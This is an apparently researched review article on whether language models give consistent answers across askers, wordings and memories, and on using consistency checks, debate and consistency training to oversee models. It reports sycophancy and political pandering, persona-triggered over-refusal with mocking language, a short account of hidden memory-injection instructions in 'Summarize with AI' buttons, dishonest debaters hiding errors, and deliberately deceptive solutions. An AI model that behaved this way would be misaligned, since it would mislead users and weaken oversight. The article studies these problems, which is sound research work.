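Small shifts like these are hard to find by comparing individual answers. Disagreement rises by only the square of the change in probability, so seeing the pattern requires thousands of answers.

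Tonneau and colleagues expanded the health, salary and legal questions from that study to 14.8 million prompts and tested three models, including GPT-5.2. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no gap between the average answers given to Black and White askers. Dialect and stated race often did produce a gap, but its size and direction depended on the cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favorable answers for Black askers and others to less favorable ones.

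They also measured how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer without a cue. The shifts for Black and White askers correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts from different kinds of cue for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. The way the model learned about the asker therefore mattered more than the asker's group. This is compatible with the results of Kearney and colleagues, because a difference between groups can be statistically significant and still be small compared with the shift that any earlier conversation causes.

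Matching the original asker's race and gender may not be enough to reproduce an error. If a false answer depends on a name in the chatbot's memory or on an earlier conversation about cars, someone of the same race and gender could ask the same question and get the correct answer.

### When the answer is missing

Accuracy scores usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they mix omissions with contradictions. Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of factual questions. They asked each question without a persona, with a persona likely to ask it, or with an unrelated persona picked at random. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) and TriviaQA (general trivia).

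| Questions and model | No persona | Relevant persona | Unrelated persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| PubMedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

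With an unrelated persona, Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest of these models, lost more than half of its correct answers on PubMedQA. The two newer models hardly changed on trivia but still did worse on medical research. For many of the lost answers, the model instead refused or claimed not to know, as in the safecracker example. People can notice a refusal and look elsewhere, but nothing in an answer that omits an allergy warning shows them that it is missing.

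The asker's attitude affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than a random persona did. On SimpleQA, its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for credulous askers, such as a casual Wikipedia reader who never checks sources, and to 16.0% for skeptical askers, who are the most likely to check. The failures were therefore not concentrated among the people least likely to notice them.

In all these tests, the system prompt told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. A preliminary experiment suggests that this helped: an unrelated persona changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original value without the instruction, but by only 0.3% with it. Tests of a model without a system prompt may therefore exaggerate a problem that a provider's own instructions already reduce.

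The study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues appeared at a 2026 conference, but its models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) date from 2024, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It refused these users on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The problem was much milder in GPT-4, which almost never refused anyone and answered the science questions with 95.4% accuracy for the less educated Iranian user and 96.2% without a biography.

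Later studies adapt this design to other questions. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) applies it to conversations about eating disorders with GLM, Gemma and Qwen models, and calls the evidence mixed on how reliably models interpret subtle signs of identity. In StabilityBench, the closest test of newer models, GPT-5's answers still changed with such cues, but the changes alone do not show whether less educated people got worse answers overall.

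### When only the confidence or emphasis changes

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give contradictory facts to people with opposite political views. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 play five characters, from far left to far right, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone, and repeated each combination 100 times. The characters argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. After each argument, the researchers asked the chatbot the same six factual questions in the same session, so the whole argument was still in its context.

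When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" to the far-right character about 60% to 70% of the time, and to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time. The other replies to conservatives typically acknowledged concerns before explaining that investigations had found no evidence, or denied only that there was credible evidence of *widespread* fraud. Someone scoring the replies claim by claim would mostly count these as denials too, so the replies differ in confidence. A reader who already suspects fraud could still take the softer reply as encouragement.

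ChatGPT almost always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the character's politics. Its explanation of global warming did not vary with ideology either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adjust their answers when a question leaves room to hedge.

The abstract of *AI Pandering* also reports that chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. DeepSeek decided when this had happened, ending the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had won the chatbot over and another if it judged that it couldn't. Some of the views were true, such as the claim that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, and others were values, such as the right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with either kind without asserting anything false, so the convergence rate is weak evidence about factual errors.

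The chatbots also recommended different news sources to characters with different politics. This could make errors harder to catch even when the chatbots give everyone the same facts, because people who check an answer against the recommended source would be relying on different evidence.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, compared the answers models gave to a wider range of askers. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as abortion access and the US trade deficit, and repeated each request for 100 personas modeled on the US population. To score a model, they converted its answers into embeddings and averaged the similarity between them. Scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

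Answers can have low similarity without conflicting on the facts, so a model's consistency score could drop even if it gave a child and an adult exactly the same facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question about security on the US-Mexico border, all the personas in one small cluster of answers were under 21. They got simpler explanations with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card, and this showed up in the embeddings as a difference in meaning.

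Asking for five facts itself creates differences between answers. If a topic has ten equally important facts and a model picks five at random each time, two lists will share only 2.5 facts on average, even though every fact in both is true. Qwen3-Max's answers about the border opened with law enforcement for one group of personas, whose average age was 39, and with geography for another, whose average age was 21. The similarity score doesn't show whether this was a difference in emphasis, with the same facts in a different order, or an omission, with enforcement missing from one group's answers.

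To find out how much of the variation was noise, Banyas and colleagues also asked each model one question 100 times with the same persona. Answers were less similar across personas than in this control for 20 of the 25 models. If each model were equally likely to go either way, 20 or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. But the people and organizations named in the answers varied more across personas than in the control for only 14 models, and 14 or more would do so by chance about a third of the time. So the personas probably changed something about the answers, but the evidence that they changed the facts is much weaker.

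In an example from *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) that readers can check, two answers differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other. When users asked about anarchism in Algeria, the answer for a Black user mentioned resistance to French colonialism and indigenous anti-authoritarian thought. The answer for a Singaporean user also mentioned resistance to colonialism, but then turned to Berber and Arab communities.

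### Askers who use different languages

Chatbots that search the web can also give people different facts because they find different pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC services. The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on questions from BBC Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% on questions from each of the other five services. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi.

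The Hindi questions came from different articles and may have been harder, so the gap does not directly measure consistency across users. A direct test would ask the same question in different languages, as the study of Swiss ballot questions did. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the US, which may have made English pages more likely to turn up.

More than 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot did not find a relevant page or relied on one with different details. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10% to 12% and answered 10%. An English speaker who asked the same question might well have gotten 10% too. The answers would then have been consistent across languages, and comparing them would not have revealed that a Hindi news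 report gave a different figure.

The audit's preprint, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), found that chatbots relied on substantially different sources for the same events. Asking a second company's chatbot is therefore more useful, because it may not have used the same mistaken page. But English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall, so an error there could reach several chatbots.

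### Accounts with memory

Testing real accounts shows what people get from chatbots that remember them. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* compared the answers that 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users received in their own accounts with answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API. On one college medicine question with a single correct option, users received contradictory answers that covered all four options.

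It is less clear how much of the contradiction came from personalization. The researchers chose questions on which the models already varied, and a chat page differs from the API in other ways besides memory. The rest of the evidence from real accounts is mostly about recommendations. When the researchers asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's lists but only 35% of the users' lists, though getting a different list misinformed no one.

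They also simulated ten users with different chat histories and gave each one 514 benchmark questions. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer that never appeared in ten runs without a history. A checker who repeated one of those questions ten times in a fresh account would have missed that answer.

Chance also explains part of this. If a model picks an option 5% of the time with or without a history, that option has about a 24% chance of appearing in one set of ten runs but not in an earlier set of ten ($0.95^{10} \times (1 - 0.95^{10})$). Most questions probably don't have such an option, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 23%, but a second set of ten runs without a history would have shown how much of it was due to chance.

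*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context, and a stored profile of the user was associated with the largest increases. The models mirrored a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately. These results concern agreement and perspective, so they do not show how many false statements memory causes. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (April 2026) noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and sources chatbots present.

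Users may not know what a chatbot has stored about them. CJR describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. Companies can add memories too. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling a chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. Someone who reported a false answer caused by such a memory might not know the memory existed, and so might have trouble explaining how to reproduce the answer.

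### Whether simulated askers resemble real ones

Simulated askers often reveal more about themselves than real people do. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with six kinds of cue to the asker's age, gender or ethnicity, including names, stated traits and conversation histories. Highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtle ones. No single cue consistently came closest to real conversation histories, because the best match depended on the task and the trait. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from one cue, especially one that real users seldom give.

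Invented profiles can also make answers vary too much. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* found that recommendations tended to vary more when the model was given a description of the user than they did across real accounts. Exaggerated profiles are still useful for finding faults, such as a model refusing to answer a geography question from a user described as a safecracker, but they are less useful for estimating how many people a fault affects. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the results from biographies written by GPT-4 and those from biographies adapted from the web pages of real PhD students.

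Bisbee and colleagues expect their estimates to be too high, because DeepSeek argued more clearly and consistently than most people would. They therefore looked for similar behavior in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In 7,674 political conversations, they counted loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" on the conservative side and "undocumented worker" on the liberal side. They gave the user and ChatGPT separate scores from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher on average.

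This is evidence that ChatGPT picks up real users' vocabulary, but a reply can use either term and make the same factual claim. To compare the factual claims, researchers would need enough users with known political views. Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 people who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative among several hundred thousand WildChat conversations.

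## Using consistency checks to oversee models that people cannot grade

A *consistency check* compares a model's answers with each other, so it can find errors without an answer key. This makes it useful when people cannot reliably grade the answers themselves, as when a model forecasts whether a law will pass by 2028 or plays chess far better than any human.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from soccer. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The tester can detect this without knowing the true answers, using only a rule that links them. The simplest rule is that the same question has the same answer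 in any wording, so a test of cross-query consistency is one kind of consistency check.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays at a superhuman level, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A beginner can't judge whether a rating is right, but can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested four rules of this kind.

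| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Failures were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still 180. The first row uses the largest change over seven rotations and reflections, so each position had more chances to fail. Leela ran in a mode that always gives the same rating to the same position, so randomness did not cause the failures. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that was a blunder. After that move, it put the chance at 0%.

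The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For the first two rules in the table, a strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
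| Sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To measure the noise baseline, they also asked identical questions four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Bail decisions are neither true nor false, and judges disagree about many of them. But nearly everyone accepts that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail, then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. A smaller model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that weighed most in each decision, half of the model's "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

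All these models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent is more relevant today. The researchers told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. But strong violations on rewordings rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve. The rise of five questions could be chance, but nothing suggested that reducing one kind of inconsistency also reduces the others.

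### Turning an inconsistency into a bet

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule on its own scale, so failures on different rules are hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measure all failures in money. They treat a model's forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against them.

The researchers first needed thousands of linked questions. They collected some from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write others, partly from news articles. They then used GPT-4o to combine questions. For example, one question was whether the US will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another was whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then. The combined question was whether both will happen, which cannot be more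 probable than either event alone. Another model call discarded sets in which the questions were not logically linked as intended. Each forecaster received the questions separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance in one wording and 40% in another. If it bought and sold bets at those prices, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 if the event happens for 40 cents, sell an identical one for 70 cents, and keep 30 cents whatever happened. With fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so the total profit would not measure how serious the inconsistency was. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trades move the price. A trader who moves it from $p_0$ to $p'$ receives $\ln p' - \ln p_0$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. In this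 example, the trader should move both prices to 55.5%.

| Bet | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First wording, from 70% down to 55.5% | −23.21 cents | +39.43 cents |
| Second wording, from 40% up to 55.5% | +32.75 cents | −29.89 cents |
| Total | +9.54 cents | +9.54 cents |

Any other shared price would lower the profit in one of the two outcomes, so 9.54 cents is the most that the trader can guarantee. For two wordings with forecasts $a$ and $b$, the guaranteed profit is

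$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right)$$

The profit is zero when the forecasts agree. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 1 cent, which is about what forecasts of 50% and 60% for the same event would give. Forecasts of 1% and 11% are also 10 points apart but give 5.7 cents. The larger profit seems right, since the second forecast is 11 times the first.

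### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A forecaster can be consistent and wrong, so Paleka and colleagues also compared the forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly the guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

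| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Cross-query consistency, in the second row, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions, possibly because a forecaster can easily achieve it without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything gives every rewording the same forecast, and its forecasts for opposites add up to 100%. However, it fails the check in the first row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

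The news results come from only about a dozen forecasters, some of which are the same model with a different prompt. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.49 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. Better models may also simply be more consistent and more accurate. To see how much general ability could explain, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, a little lower than those for all ten checks together.

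If inconsistency caused the poor forecasts, removing it should improve them. The researchers built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several linked questions and replaces the model's answer with the trader's corrected price. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but it did not reliably become more consistent on the others or more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

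They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can then see whether the models that were most consistent beforehand were also the most accurate.

### Cross-examining a debater

All these checks need a rule written in advance. In *debate*, an opponent looks for the flaw instead. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question that a human judge could not settle alone. They divide their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until the judge has to decide only one simple point.

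Researchers who tried this with human debaters in 2019 found that a dishonest one could escape by using ambiguous words. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The argument is that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10, which makes five. The opponent can challenge only one step:

- If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater replies that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7.
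- If the opponent objects that the argument counts 5 twice, the debater replies that "between 5 and 10" starts above 5.

Each reply successfully defends the step under attack. The judge looks only at that step and may not realize that the meaning would have been different if the opponent had attacked the other step.

Cross-examination prevents this evasion. The opponent can question a separate copy of the debater, saved before the objection, which has to say whether the range includes 5 without knowing which step is under attack. If it says yes, the argument counts 5 twice, and if it says no, the second range contains only one prime. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. This resembles two users comparing what a chatbot told them, except that the opponent picks the most damaging question.

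Debaters used the same trick in real debates about physics. In one, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and an air bubble inside it, depending on the objection. Cross-examination seemed to help in such cases, but the evidence is a handful of worked examples without a measured success rate.

### Why fixed answers make harder problems checkable

The theoretical case for cross-examination is much stronger. Suppose a short rule determines which points are linked in a network of $2^{100}$ points. A debater claims that the whole network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. Nobody could write out such a coloring, and the judge has time to ask about only a few points.

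Suppose the claim is false and the debater can adapt its answers. The judge asks about one point and the debater says red, then the judge asks about a linked point and the debater says blue. The debater has no coloring in mind and invents each color to fit its previous answers. In a network this large, a few questions may never force it to give two linked points the same color.

Suppose the judge asks a different copy each question, and no copy sees the questions put to the others. The copies have to follow one fixed coloring, or they will sometimes give different colors for the same point. Since no valid coloring exists, every fixed coloring has at least one link whose two ends have the same color. The opponent names such a link, the judge asks two copies for the colors of its ends, and their matching answers refute the claim.

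Computer scientists describe the difference with two classes of problems. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary debate can settle every problem in this class but none outside it, because a debate is a game with a short transcript, and a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory for each.

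With cross-examination, debate can settle every problem in NEXP. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer could verify in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, like a full coloring of the network. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and, most theorists believe, many harder problems.

Debate is the strongest case of consistency enabling checking. Holding a debater to fixed answers can let a judge settle a claim they could not settle if the debater were free to change its answers. The debater doesn't have to be consistent by nature, as long as it loses whenever its opponent exposes a contradiction. In the forecasting tests, by contrast, consistency was at best a sign of accuracy.

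The proof makes strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can find the one bad link in an enormous network. The opponent also knows how the other debater's copies will answer. The copies cannot exchange messages, and the judge always decides the last simple step correctly.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate.

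RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime with an argument in two steps: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and itself. The opponent knows that one step must be false but would have to find a factor to know which. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the words are clear and every copy of the debater can give the same answers.

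A judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since it would take a factoring breakthrough to support it. The researchers were more worried about physics, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying and saw no clear way to tell these from honest ones. The judge also can't just believe a debater who insists that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long honest argument. Checking steps at random helps little, since if one step in 1,000 is false, 20 checks will find it only 2% of the time.

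When the theory assumes that the debaters have limited computing power, the guarantee shrinks to roughly the arguments short enough to write out and check in full. Cross-examination can stop a debater from changing its story, but it does not reveal the error in a consistent false story.

### Agreement in place of correct answers

Some researchers use agreement among a model's answers to train it when nobody can supply correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a set of examples, such as claims to mark true or false, and then trains the model on those labels.

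ICM searches for labels that predict each other. For every example $x_i$, the model estimates the probability of its label $y_i$ given all the other labeled examples. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts $I$, a count of contradictions:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Without the second part, the model could mark every claim true, which would make each label easy to predict. The rule that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true prevents this. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then takes one example at a time, gives it the label that the other labels make most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change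 that lowers the score, mostly early on.

On tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

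One test of ICM comes close to overseeing a model that people cannot grade. The task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM was 80% accurate, and people were about 60% accurate. The people's labels never contradicted each other, so a check for logical consistency would not have caught their errors.

ICM can't pick up an idea that the model doesn't already associate with the task. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing at identifying the preferred poems.

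Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the missing supervision comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it and divide equally among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. Someone who answered each question separately could choose mustard and ketchup, which only 17.5% of people use together, whereas the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both.

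They treat debate, in which two sides keep rewriting their arguments in response to each other, as an exact instance of this search for coherence, and ICM as a close relative. They also prove that, within a family of methods that favor answers with short descriptions, using a pretrained model to measure coherence gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound depends on how well the model's training text, which supplies the supervision, already reflects the truth.

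In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, along with solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the model rated them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on how well the solutions in a group predicted each other. A wrong solution that looks plausible alone may fit badly with other solutions on the same topic. However, GPT-5 was deceptive on instruction, and a model trained to deceive might make its wrong solutions consistent with each other.

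In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of each other. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the correct answers. Runs sometimes collapsed in early trials, so the researchers generated half of the new answers from the original prompt, which did not include the revised answers.

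The search could settle on a conspiracy theory whose parts all support each other. Qiu and colleagues argue that most such theories would not score well because they conflict with too much of what a pretrained model has learned, but they leave open whether this is always enough to identify the truth. Their argument works for falsehoods that conflict with the training text, but it is much weaker for mistakes that the text repeats.

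### When a model grades its own work

Developers often have a model review its own output, such as a program it has just written. The review is useful only if the model applies the same standard when it reviews as when it writes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this for 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance.

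In each test, a model writes something that should have a certain property, then judges whether it does. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. Models sometimes failed to choose "none of the above". In another test, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a soccer field and later denied that the line had all of them.

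Mancoridis and Hitzig then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. On a consistency scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they estimated that a model that scored 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

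This seems to contradict the forecasting results, where more consistent models tended to be more accurate. But Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests are easier to pass while being wrong. A model that approves whatever it reads will agree with itself on many of them, and will also approve its own mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their scores don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. The link also weakened substantially when they removed one test, which measures whether a model endorses an answer backed by incomplete reasoning.

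The result is a correlation across only ten models, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it worse. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, so a hospital could not use consistency scores to decide which of a model's answers to double-check. It could treat a high score as a reason to bring in an outside reviewer, because a consistent model's review of its own answers may miss the same errors that repeating the question misses.

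### Falsehoods that pass every check

A model that reasons well from one false belief will pass all of these checks. If it treats MSG as a poison, it can reject every claim that MSG is safe, rate a dish with MSG as more dangerous than the same dish without it, and give the same answer however the question is worded. To catch the error, a tester has to check the belief against something known independently, such as how often people who eat MSG every day fall ill.

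A model may also be consistent only on the questions that testers asked. If a tester runs 3,000 randomly chosen checks and finds no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that answers 200 million questions a week could still fail up to 200,000 times a week at that rate. The estimate also covers only questions like the ones in the sample.

Testers find more failures if they search for weak points. Fluri and colleagues used a search program to look for chess positions that Leela would rate inconsistently, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar approach for forecasts, in which an adversarial model keeps writing new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Training the forecaster on a fixed list of checks would not prepare it for these.

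## Training models to answer the same way

Developers can also train a model to pass simpler checks, such as giving the same answer whatever the asker believes. In *consistency training*, they train it to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter. This doesn't require a set of correct answers, because the model's own answer to one prompt becomes the target for another.

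### Copying the answer to a neutral question

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. The simpler one is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced in 2024:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
2. Record the model's answer.
3. Add a cue that should not matter, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
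4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the prompt with the cue.

The training minimizes $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt with the cue and $y$ is the recorded answer. This loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write $y$, whether or not $y$ is correct.

The recorded answers should come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy on the MMLU test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

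The other method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at every layer. ACT records the activations for the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce nearly the same ones when it reads the prompt with the cue. The penalty is the squared difference between the two sets of activations, computed only over the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts.

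Before training, the researchers checked that matching activations could work. While a small Gemma model read prompts with cues, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure to only 65%.

The table shows the results of training. The first number in each cell is how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on MMLU without cues.

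| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models, mostly without losing accuracy. On Gemini, the strongest of the five models, BCT gained 3.2 points but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

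Even an unbiased model would sometimes pick the suggested wrong answer by mistake. If Gemini's errors without a cue were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick each one about 3% of the time. With a cue, it picked the suggested one 14% of the time before BCT and 10.8% afterward. By this estimate, BCT removed about a third of the cue's effect on Gemini, and between a third and just under half of its effect on the other models.

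This reduction helps people who already believe a falsehood and so are unlikely to object to it. After training, more of them get the answer a neutral asker would get.

### Rewordings, languages and political opponents

The same idea works for other differences between prompts. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models to handle reworded questions. The training examples contain instructions to restate the question in the model's own words, write a paraphrase, and check that the model would choose the same option for both. Choi calculated each model's accuracy on three wordings of every question and measured the spread of the three figures by their standard deviation. The table shows this spread in percentage points, converted from Choi's logarithmic score. A smaller spread means more consistent answers.

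| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.3 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
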